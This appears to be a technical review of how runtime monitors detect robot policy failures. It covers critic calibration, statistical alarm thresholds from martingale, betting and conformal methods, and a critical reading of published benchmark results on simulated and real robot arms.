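For a step-counting critic, the designer collects every recorded moment at which the critic predicted 12 and checks that its predictions one step later average 11. The same check applies to every other predicted value.

The true value function always passes the check, so a critic that fails by more than sampling noise can explain has value errors for the policy that the check evaluates. A critic with value errors can still pass, because errors within a group can cancel. Suppose the critic predicts 12 equally often at two locations. On the next step, the prediction falls by 2 at one location and doesn't fall at the other. The average fall is 1, which is the correct amount, so the critic passes even though the robot stalls at the second location.

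van der Laan and Kallus express this limit as a bound with two parts. The value error is at most

(√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error).

The refinement error is the error of the best predictor that uses only the critic's output. It is large if the critic predicts the same value for states whose true values differ. C measures how far the policy drifts from the states in the sample. In the best case C is 1, and with γ = 0.99 the multiplier is then 100. A designer can estimate the calibration error from recorded transitions, but the refinement error depends on the unknown true values, so a low calibration error doesn't guarantee a low value error.

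Estimating the calibration error also involves squaring, so the slippery floor could distort it. To avoid this, van der Laan and Kallus multiply each transition's TD error by the average TD error at similar predictions, estimated without that transition. The other transitions provide the second sample that double sampling needs, so the robot doesn't have to repeat a step from the same state. If the critic is perfect, the products average about zero even on the slippery floor.

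They also propose a repair that corrects each prediction without retraining the critic. If a critic predicts half the true time everywhere, the correction learns to double its output. They tested the repair on frozen critics for 11 policies in the simulated Hopper task, with 20 random splits of the data. The calibration error fell to 77% of its original value, but the mean squared Bellman error and the error in the predicted policy values hardly changed, at 100.2% and 97.8%. The repair corrected the critics' scale on average but left most of their other errors in place.

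For a frozen critic, calibration is mainly a check to run before deployment, because it averages over many recorded steps and can't be used to judge a single run. The recordings must include failures as often as they naturally occur. For example, with a reward of 1 on arrival, the correct value at the entrance to the teleporter with the sealed room is 0.49. If the recordings contain only successful runs, the TD error there is always 0.49 − 0.98 = −0.49, so even a perfect critic fails the check.

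## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its running score crosses a threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold by fixing a false-alarm rate. A rate of 5%, for example, means that at most 5% of the runs that are going well may trigger an alarm at any point during the run. Designers can calculate the threshold if they assume the critic is correct; otherwise, they have to measure it on recorded runs.

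### The null hypothesis of a correct critic

A statistical test looks for evidence against a default assumption, called the null hypothesis. For a value monitor, the null hypothesis is that the critic is correct for the policy the robot is running. If so, the Bellman equation implies that each TD error is zero on average, whatever has happened so far in the run. If the progress shortfall is 4 now, its expected value after the next step is therefore also 4. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The shortfall on the slippery floor behaves the same way, rising or falling by 1 with equal chance.

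The sum of TD errors is still a martingale if the monitor multiplies each error by a weight fixed before the step, such as the discount factor γ^t. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) bases critic training on this property, and its choice of weights affects how noisy the learned values are. The same idea can be used to test a model during a run. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) splits the change in value along a trajectory into a difference between endpoints and a sum of errors with mean zero, then shows that a correct model passes the paper's tests with high probability.

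### A worst-case bound

Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can stray by chance. If no TD error is larger than c in either direction, the probability that the shortfall reaches b at any point in n steps is at most exp(−b²/(2nc²)). Setting this equal to the false-alarm rate α gives the threshold

b = c √(2n ln(1/α)).

For a 100-step run, a 1% false-alarm rate and errors of at most 1 step, the threshold is about 30. A stuck robot reaches it after 31 stalled steps, which is slow but usable. If errors can be as large as 5 steps, the threshold rises to about 152. A robot that stalls for all 100 steps has a shortfall of 100, so the monitor cannot detect a stall in a run of this length. To trigger the alarm, the run would have to last at least 231 steps, with the robot stuck from the beginning.

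The bound is weak because it allows for an error of size c at every step. Suppose the maze has one teleporter, which causes a TD error of 4.5 in either direction, and everything else is deterministic. With a correct critic, the shortfall never exceeds 4.5, but the formula gives a threshold of 137. A designer who knows that only one step can have such an error can replace nc² with the sum of the squared limits for the individual steps. This lowers the threshold to about 14, but few designers know their environment well enough to do it.

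### A test by betting

Betting tests can be faster because they use the critic's current prediction as well as a limit on the errors. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses one to detect changes in the images that a classifier receives, and describes it as a game. The monitor starts with one unit of pretend money and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation, using only past observations to set the size of the bet. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the money is unlikely to grow much under any strategy.

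Each bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by a nonnegative factor that averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the running product is then a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the run lasts. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies the same rule to video object trackers.

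The following calculation for the maze robot is a worked example and does not come from a published monitor. It assumes that the critic uses a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor γ, and that the critic's values lie between 0 and 1 and equal 1 at the goal. It also assumes that the null hypothesis holds exactly and that the monitor has a separate way to check for arrival.

Let V be the value at the current state and V′ the value at the next. The TD error is δ = V − γV′, which averages zero under the null hypothesis. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λδ, where λ is the stake. Since V′ is at most 1, δ is never below V − γ, and for V below γ the wealth can't become negative if λ is at most 1/(γ − V). In a stall V′ = V, so δ = (1 − γ)V. With the largest stake, each stalled step multiplies the wealth by

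1 + (1 − γ)V/(γ − V).

With γ = 0.99 and a critic that predicts 3 remaining steps, V is about 0.970 and each stalled step multiplies the wealth by 1.49. The wealth passes the alarm threshold of 20 after 8 stalled steps. If V is 0.8, or about 22 predicted steps, the factor is only 1.042 and the alarm takes 73 stalled steps.

These factors follow from how likely a stall can be under a correct critic. The value has to rise on average at each step, so if it can stay at 0.970, it must also have some chance of rising. The best possible outcome is immediate arrival, which limits the chance of no change to 67% per step. Eight unchanged steps in a row then have a probability of at most 4%. At V = 0.8, the limit is 96% per step, so a stall far from the goal is much weaker evidence that the critic is wrong.

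When the robot drives toward the wall that its critic doesn't account for, the TD errors are zero for nine steps and the betting test's wealth stays at 1. The robot then stalls where the critic predicts 3 more steps to the goal, and the test raises an alarm at step 17. For a step-counting critic with TD errors of at most 1, a threshold set by Azuma's bound at the same 5% false-alarm rate over 100 steps would not raise an alarm until step 34.

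Betting the largest stake is risky, however. If V rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in one step, the monitor loses 48% of its wealth. If the critic falsely signals arrival, the wealth drops to zero and stays there during any later stall. Betting half the largest stake limits the loss in any single step to half the wealth, but the alarms in the two stalls then take 14 and 144 steps.

The monitor can also use the universal portfolio method, which divides its money among all possible fractions of the largest stake. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) shows that, even without knowing the best fixed fraction in advance, the logarithm of the monitor's wealth after t steps is at most ln(t + 1)/2 + ln 2 below the logarithm of the wealth that fraction would have produced. For a robot that stalls from the start, this guarantees an alarm within 13 steps at V = 0.970 and within 151 steps at V = 0.8.

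A correct critic can output a value above γ only at the goal. If the critic outputs such a value and the separate check shows that the robot has not arrived, the null hypothesis is false, so a false arrival doesn't need a betting test.

### Drift when the critic describes another policy

The null hypothesis is usually false even when nothing has gone wrong, because critics often predict the value of the best policy rather than the robot's own. The average TD error in each state then equals the value lost through the robot's choice of action, so the shortfall drifts upward. If a robot still explores and takes one step in twenty backwards, each backward step adds 2 to its shortfall, for an average of 0.1 per step.

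This drift can set off an alarm on a good run. The robot that needs 60 steps where the shortest route has 40 ends with a shortfall of 20. Azuma's bound for 60 steps, errors of at most 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate is 19, so an alarm sounds just before the robot arrives. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, because the critic doesn't describe this robot, but the designer already knew that and wanted the alarm to signal failures.

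One remedy is to weaken the null hypothesis to allow an average TD error of up to κ per step. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* builds a tolerance into its bets in this way. For a step-counting critic whose TD errors are never below −1, the wealth factor becomes (1 + δ)/(1 + κ). With κ = 1/3, the average drift of the 60-step robot, a stalled step multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a normal step by 0.75.

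Because of the tolerance, each normal step lowers the monitor's wealth, so a later stall takes longer to detect. A robot that stalls from the start triggers the 5% alarm after 8 steps. If it first makes nine normal steps, the wealth falls to 0.075 and the alarm takes 14 stalled steps. After 40 normal steps, the alarm takes 36 stalled steps. The tolerance also has to cover the average error in every state, so κ = 1/3 is too low for a robot that loses time mostly at corners.

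Another remedy is to learn what the scores look like in successful and failed runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for language-model agents that solve problems in several steps, with a second model that scores each step. Its statistic is the probability of the scores so far in a failed run divided by their probability in a successful one. If these probabilities were exact, the ratio would be a martingale on successful runs and Ville's threshold would apply. But they have to be estimated, and with a refined version of Ville's threshold, the false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted level on two of the three datasets in the paper's main comparison. On one of those two the excess was small, 41% against a target of 40%, but a designer can't know the size of the error in advance.

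### Thresholds from successful runs

Conformal prediction avoids these assumptions by taking the threshold from calibration rollouts. It works with any score, including the shortfall of a critic with known faults. The designer collects n successful runs, computes the score at every step and keeps the highest score from each run. After sorting these n maxima, the designer uses the one at position

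k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new run's score exceeds this value.

If a new run is successful and comes from the same conditions as the n calibration rollouts, its maximum is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 maxima. The chance that it lies above the k-th smallest calibration maximum is therefore at most α. With 19 calibration runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration maximum. With 18 runs, k is still 19 but there are only 18 maxima, so a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 runs. A 1% rate requires at least 99.

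Setting the threshold on each run's maximum score also accounts for all the checks in that run. A monitor that checks its score at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 100 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of good runs would trigger at least one.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without this correction. Its monitor, FIPER, scores how unfamiliar a robot's observations are and how uncertain its actions are, and raises an alarm when both scores are too high. One version sets a separate threshold for each time step from the scores at that step, which doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate for the whole run. It flagged 35% of successful runs, against 13% for a constant threshold on each run's maximum score, though it also caught more failures. Even the constant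 threshold exceeded the target rates of 1% to 10% on average, probably in part because some test runs took place under changed conditions.

The 5% guarantee is an average over the sets of calibration runs that the designer might have collected. With 19 runs, about one threshold in seven has an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. A single odd run, such as one in which the robot got stuck for 15 steps and then escaped, can also set the threshold.

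Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter version that limits the false-alarm rate, with high probability, for the particular calibration set used. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, a designer needs at least 59 successful runs. In their experiments, they split the permitted rate between the two sources of error, so a total of 5% requires at least 116 runs. They note that calibrating on failed runs would control missed failures instead, but such runs are often scarce or dangerous to collect.

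A guarantee over all goals can also hide large differences between them. If a quarter of the goals are far away and all the false alarms occur on trips to those goals, an overall rate of 5% means a rate of 20% for distant goals. The designer can set a separate threshold for each range of starting predictions, but each range needs its own 19 runs.

### Windows and cumulative sums

The threshold also depends on how far back the score looks. A sum since the start of the run can hide a later stall, while a sliding window adds up only the most recent TD errors. The resetting sum of TD errors is a simple cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control. The general version also subtracts an allowance κ from the running total C at each step:

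C(t + 1) = max(0, C(t) + δ(t) − κ).

The allowance absorbs the drift of a policy that is somewhat slower than the critic predicts.

The table shows how many steps each score needs to reach 10 for a step-counting critic. The slow robot wastes every second step. In the last column, the prediction falls by 2 on each of ten steps, and then the robot gets stuck.

| Score | Stuck robot | Slow robot | Stuck after a pessimistic start |
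|---|---|---|---|
| Sum since the start | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Window of 15 steps | 10 | never | 13 |
| Resetting sum, no allowance | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Resetting sum, allowance of 1/3 | 15 | 58 | 15 |

These delays use the same threshold for every score, but the scores have different false-alarm rates. Each reset gives the sum another chance to reach the threshold, so on the slippery floor, resetting without an allowance roughly doubles the probability of a false alarm when the threshold is high. Azuma's bound for the ordinary sum doesn't apply to the resetting sum. A designer should therefore calibrate each score separately, using the maximum it reaches in each successful run.

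Published monitors differ in how much of a run they sum over. STAC, an earlier monitor, sums the disagreement between a robot's successive action plans over the whole run. Römer and colleagues argue that such a sum detects failed runs mainly because they last longer, and they prefer a sliding window. They also found that using only the current step raised false alarms on most successful runs. Their objection to long sums applies fully to squared TD errors, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. It applies less to the shortfall, whose positive and negative errors cancel when the critic is right. But it applies again when the policy is mismatched, because the resulting drift grows with the length of the run.

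It is best to train the score and choose the window length and allowance on runs separate from the calibration rollouts. If the designer tries twenty windows on the calibration rollouts and keeps the one with the most convenient threshold, those rollouts are no longer new data. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee strictly requires separate data for training and calibration, although they used the same runs for both and found this worked well.

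Running several monitors together also changes the false-alarm rate. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs separate tests on a robot's inputs and outputs, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The combined rate can reach 2% if either test can raise an alarm by itself, but it can't exceed either test's own rate if both must agree, as in FIPER.

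### Thresholds that change during a run

On the slippery floor, a correct critic's shortfall is typically about 3 steps in size after ten steps and 10 after a hundred. A constant threshold has to allow for the late fluctuations, so it is higher than necessary near the start. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a threshold that varies over time. At each step, it equals the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. A new successful run should stay below the threshold for its whole length with probability 1 − α.

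To build such a band for the shortfall, a designer can use half the calibration rollouts to estimate the average shortfall and its spread at each step. For each rollout in the other half, the designer computes how many spreads the shortfall is above the average at each step and keeps the largest value. Applying the conformal rule to these values gives the margin in spreads. A 5% rate requires 19 rollouts in the second half, or 38 in total with an even split.

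Robot experiments often have few calibration runs. Römer and colleagues calibrated each of their two real-robot tasks on 10 successful runs. Even if all 10 are used to set the threshold, they are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

A navigation robot's trips differ in length, so a band indexed by elapsed time suits it poorly, as does a fixed schedule. It makes more sense to index the band by the fraction of the initially predicted time that has elapsed.

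### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees require new successful runs to resemble the calibration rollouts. Bhardwaj and colleagues calibrate their progress monitor on held-out demonstrations rather than on runs of the robot's own policy. This is convenient because the demonstrations already exist. But if the policy is slower or clumsier than the demonstrator, even its successful runs progress more slowly than the demonstrations, and the real false-alarm rate can exceed the intended one.

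Changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues tested robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, then crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or used a towel of a new colour. With bands calibrated under normal conditions, some scores flagged every run, including the successful ones. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. In simulation, bands calibrated under normal conditions still worked after the camera moved up by 10 cm mid-run. The effect of a change therefore has to be measured. For a shortfall monitor, anything that slows the robot is likely to cause false alarms.

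A second test can check for such changes across runs. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict which of two recordings is more recent. If conditions have not changed, the network is right half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies a martingale by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The system raises an alarm when the martingale reaches 100, which limits false alarms to 1%. Reaching that threshold takes at least 13 recordings. Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes between runs and say that it should not trigger an intervention during a run.

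A designer could apply the same idea to the monitor's own scores. If the calibration still fits, about half of new successful runs should have a maximum shortfall above the calibration median. A long series of successful runs above that median suggests the threshold is out of date.

Recalibrating on recent runs brings the false-alarm rate back down, but it can also make the monitor treat the critic's errors as normal. Suppose the robot with the unseen wall sometimes takes the corridor and succeeds, ending with a shortfall of 28. If one successful run in ten ends this way, a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate of 5% must be at least 28. When the robot next drives into the wall, its shortfall starts to grow after step 9, but the alarm comes no earlier than step 38. The designer also has to confirm each recorded success without using the critic. Otherwise, false arrivals count as successes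 in the calibration rollouts, and their low scores help set the threshold.

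## Testing the monitor: results from simulated and real robots

A calibrated threshold limits how often a monitor interrupts good runs, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor detects failures. Measuring how many failures it detects requires recorded runs with known outcomes, including plenty of failures. Most of the results below come from robot arms that follow written instructions and have no goal-conditioned critic. The results are still informative because the monitors for these arms also compute a running score and compare it with a threshold.

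### What a fair test needs

A monitor can catch every failure by raising an alarm on every run. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested monitors on two simulated robots that close a box. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs flagged every run, probably because the new box looked unfamiliar. A test should therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and include successful runs under changed conditions.

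The number of successful test runs limits how precisely a test can measure the false alarm rate. With one false alarm in ten such runs, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

Many papers report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Episode-level AUROC uses the highest score in each run. State-level AUROC uses individual time steps, and is the probability that a random step after a failure has begun scores higher than a random step from all the others.

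State-level AUROC and detection delay both require someone to mark when each failure began, and that moment can be ambiguous. If the maze robot turns toward the unseen wall at step 0 and hits it at step 9, an alarm at step 19 is either 19 or 10 steps late. The tester should choose a rule for marking the start of a failure before looking at the monitor's scores.

The test should also include tasks that were not part of the monitor's training. For the maze robot, these would be new goals and new mazes.

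### Elapsed time as a baseline

The simplest monitor is a timeout, which raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than almost all successful runs. In many simulators, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Ranking runs by their length then gives an episode-level AUROC of 1 without using any information about what the robot did. The same difference in length also raises the AUROC of any score that tends to grow over time.

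Cutting all runs to the same length removes this advantage at the episode level but not at the state level. Suppose every run lasts 100 steps, half of all runs fail, and each failure begins halfway through. All failure steps are then in the second half of a run, so elapsed time alone gives a state-level AUROC of 0.83. A fair test therefore needs to report how well elapsed time does by itself.

A progress monitor can be useful even if a timeout eventually catches the same failures, because it can detect them much earlier on long trips. In the wall example, the critic predicts 12 steps. A timeout at one and a half times that prediction triggers at step 18, just before the progress shortfall reaches 10 at step 19, so the monitor doesn't help. But if the initial prediction is 100 steps and the robot gets stuck after 10, the shortfall reaches 10 at step 20, while the timeout doesn't trigger until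 step 150. A test with only short trips may not show this advantage.

### A linear progress readout in simulation

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their progress monitor on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fitted the monitor's linear readout of the network's activations on 240 successful demonstrations from six simulated tasks and used another 60 to calibrate the threshold. They then recorded 600 runs of the model, half of them failures, and marked by hand when each failure began.

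They compared it with several other monitors, including SAFE and Robometer. SAFE trains a small network on the same kind of activations but also needs examples of failed runs. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step's activations separately, and another, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory. Robometer is a separate four-billion-parameter model that estimates task progress from video. The table includes the version they fine-tuned on successful and failed runs from these tasks.

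| Monitor | Episode AUROC | State AUROC | Episode AUROC, unseen tasks | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Average point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear progress readout | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | not tested | 72% | 56% |

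The readout performed well for such a simple method. It needed no failed runs for training and took 0.026 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 550 for Robometer. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The readout performed almost as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones, while the score for the activation-based version of FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' method, fell from 0.904 to 0.634.

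The readout was weaker at locating failures within a run, and seven of the monitors in the full comparison had a higher state-level AUROC. It also raised alarms late in the run, having caught only 19% of the failures by the halfway point of the failed runs. The average detection point, which the paper defines using only the failures caught, was 60% of the way through the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the onset of the failures but don't report the delay between onset and alarm, so an alarm 60% of the way through could be prompt or very late.

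They also don't compare the readout with elapsed time alone or cut the runs to equal length. This matters because their score is the predicted fraction of the run remaining minus (1 − t/μ), where t is the number of steps elapsed and μ is the average number of steps in a successful run. If the readout had learned nothing and always returned the same number, the score would still rise by 1/μ at every step and would rank runs purely by length.

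Even an informative readout gives long runs high scores. If its output isn't negative, the score is at least t/μ − 1, so a run lasting twice the average length ends with a score of at least 1. A perfect readout gives a successful run of average length a score of 0 throughout. Some of the AUROC of 0.909 may therefore come from failed runs lasting longer.

A separate experiment in the paper suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of readout to the activations of four networks. The episode-level results ranged from 0.61 for Robometer before fine-tuning to 0.93 for the robot policy. If all four used the same clock term, the difference must come from the readouts. But a noisy readout can obscure a useful clock, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the clock contributed.

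The same doubt applies to SAFE-MLP. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) that its score accumulates over a run and can never fall. When they controlled for run length, its AUROC on unseen tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across six combinations of policy and benchmark, compared with 0.896 in the table. The policies and tasks also differed, so run length may not explain the gap.

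### The same readout on a real arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm with 120 runs, with ten successes and ten failures in each of six tasks. The table gives the state-level AUROC for each task. For the third column, they trained the readout without that task.

| Task | Linear readout | Linear readout, task unseen | FAIL-Detect on activations | Robometer, fine-tuned |
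|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Lift one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

No monitor was best at everything. The paper reports an average of 0.78 for the linear readout, the highest of any monitor, but the plain mean of its six values is 0.72. For FAIL-Detect, the reported average is 0.69 and the plain mean is 0.76, so it ranks above the linear readout by the plain mean. The task results are therefore a better guide than the averages.

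The bean-pouring result of 0.26 is especially odd. It means that steps after a failure usually scored lower than other steps, yet a readout with no training on pouring scored 0.84. The value may be a misprint, since 0.62 would make the mean exactly 0.78, but the other monitors' averages don't match their task values either, so this is only a guess. Small samples could also contribute. An episode-level AUROC of 0.8 from ten successes and ten failures has a standard error of about 0.1, and steps within one run are too similar to count as independent evidence.

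Bhardwaj and colleagues say pouring is hard to monitor because beans can spill by chance while the arm moves normally, and a few spilled beans take up a tiny part of the image. The arm still completes the pouring motion, so measured progress can look normal in a run that has already failed. The same problem would arise with a maze robot's critic if the robot dropped its cargo on the way but still reached its goal on time.

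### Predicting success from a run in progress

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues predict the probability that a run will succeed and update it at every step. They evaluate these predictions with a sequential version of the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. In the sequential version, they compute it at each point in the run, over many runs.

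The best possible prediction under this score is a value function. Suppose that 70% of runs with a certain history go on to succeed. A prediction of p then has an expected squared error of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is smallest when p is 0.7. The same argument applies to every history, so the best predictor always returns the probability of success given what has happened so far. If a run earns a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, without a discount, this is exactly the value of the policy being run.

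Methods for training critics can therefore also train a failure detector. The usual approach teaches the detector to predict the final outcome from every step of a recorded run. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal-difference (TD) training, which moves each prediction toward the next one and only the last prediction toward the outcome. They use the TD error only for training, because a constant success probability during a stall produces no TD error to trigger an alarm. Their alarm sounds when the predicted probability of failure exceeds a conformal threshold.

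They tested the method on four vision-language-action models, using the simulated benchmark LIBERO and recordings from two kinds of real arm, WidowX and Franka. They averaged each result over 21 different splits of the tasks into seen and unseen. In LIBERO, successful runs end early and failures last up to 520 steps, so to control for run length they computed AUROC only up to the length of each task's shortest run. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes failures that begin late. The WidowX and Franka runs already had a fixed length for each task.

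The table shows how changing only the training method affected results on unseen tasks for the version of SAFE with a memory. The original result comes first in each pair.

| Policy and benchmark | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 → 0.218 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 → 0.153 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 → 0.100 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 → 0.163 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
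| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 → 0.215 | 0.57 → 0.68 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 → 0.097 | 0.65 → 0.83 |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in five of the six cases but AUROC in only three. The two measures can differ because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the Brier score also penalizes probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. For SAFE-MLP's network, temporal-difference training gave a lower AUROC than ordinary training on the outcome in all 12 comparisons, six on seen tasks and six on unseen ones. The paper claims the best AUROC on unseen tasks in four of the six cases, counting all its variants. On WidowX, the original SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.73 for the best new variant.

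The Brier scores should also be compared with a baseline. UniVLA succeeded in 90.6% of its LIBERO runs, so a predictor that always returned 0.906 would score about 0.085, better than the 0.100 in the table. On the Franka arm, where half the runs failed, a constant prediction of 0.5 would score 0.25. The original SAFE scored worse than that, and temporal-difference training made it slightly better.

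A version that used only the policy's action probabilities, not its internal activations, improved more consistently, with a higher AUROC on unseen tasks in all five cases where the policy provides these probabilities. This is useful to an operator who can query a commercial policy but can't inspect it. But the predictor did not transfer to another robot. After training on OpenVLA's simulated runs, it had an AUROC of 0.54 on the WidowX arm, and its Brier score of 0.413 was far worse than that of a constant guess.

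Individual recordings suggest that such predictors can respond to stalls. In one successful run, the predicted probability of failure rose around step 140, when the arm got stuck while trying to drop a can of soup into a basket. The probability fell after the arm recovered, around step 275. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues report that all their methods reliably detected arms that got stuck or moved slowly back and forth, but don't give a separate detection rate for these failures.

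They also used the predictor to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten actions, a simulator computed the result of each, and the robot executed the one with the best predicted outcome. On three unseen tasks, the success rate reached 55%. The paper gives the improvement over the unmodified policy as 15% in its introduction and 13% in its results. With a predictor trained directly on outcomes, the success rate reached 50%.

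This is evidence that the predictions were accurate enough to rank a few similar actions. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the failure-detection results come from runs in which the predictor had no influence on the robot. Once the predictor chooses the actions, its errors also affect which states the robot visits, so it is a less independent monitor.

### Erratic failures and failures to make progress

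Agia and colleagues divide failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot's plans keep changing, and it may jitter or hit something. In a failure to make progress, the robot acts consistently but gets no closer to finishing its task, for example because it has stalled or put an object in the wrong place. Their monitor, Sentinel, runs a separate detector for each kind and raises an alarm if either detects a failure.

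Sentinel uses STAC to detect erratic failures by adding up the disagreement between successive action plans where they overlap. To detect failures to make progress, it uses a general vision-language model, which receives the video so far and a description of the task and assesses whether the robot is still making progress.

In simulated tests where most failures were failures to make progress, STAC alone caught 44% of them. Combining it with a vision-language model caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. This result matters for critic exploitation because a robot that keeps pushing against a wall has perfectly consistent plans, so a consistency check can miss it. In such a system, the progress shortfall would replace the vision-language model and require much less computation than the model, which took 14 seconds per response on average in 2024.

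The strengths were reversed in the box-closing test, where failures were mainly erratic. STAC caught 99% of the failures, while the vision-language model caught 77%. Under normal conditions, STAC raised its alarms after 7 seconds on average, and the vision-language model after 21.

On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 69%. Sentinel is often quoted as detecting over 97% of failures across its simulated and real tests. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), repeats this figure and divides failures into the same two categories. The 2024 paper acknowledges that these categories may not cover every failure.

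Agia and colleagues also give the vision-language model the elapsed time and the time limit so that it can distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. Some of its detections may therefore be based on the elapsed time alone, and only a comparison with a timeout would show how many.

Detection rates can also depend heavily on the policy. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated test, which used a different kind of policy, STAC had an episode-level AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance. The two studies don't contradict each other, but a builder can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for a new robot.

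### What an early-warning readout detects

A high AUROC can also hide what a monitor has learned. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of a simulated robot's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then fitted a linear readout to the policy's activations to recognize the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, it distinguished the last 15 steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the policy's actions changed under small image disturbances scored 0.496.

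Mahato and Ren caution that the readout may partly recognize familiar scenes, because the runs used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without refitting the readout, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They conclude that the readout can separate these steps in retrospect, but not that it can predict failures in new runs.

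Elapsed time is another possible explanation. When no specific event, such as a dropped object, marked the failure, Mahato and Ren used the time limit as the moment of failure. In those runs, the steps to be recognized are always the last ones before the limit, so a clock could identify them perfectly. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the readout may respond to task progress rather than to failure.

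The monitor also gave many warnings. With the threshold set so that 5% of steps in undisturbed runs exceeded it, the best readout still began a new warning 3.32 times per undisturbed run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs even with an undisturbed camera. But the steps just before a failure are rare, so even a good ranking places many ordinary steps near the top.

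### How many alarms are real

The same effect occurs between runs. In most of these tests, about half the runs fail, because the researchers need enough failures to measure. A useful robot fails much less often, so a larger share of its alarms are false.

Take the linear readout's simulated results, a detection rate of 64% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and apply them to 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
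|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 | 25 | 93% |
| 10% | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 49.5 | 11% |

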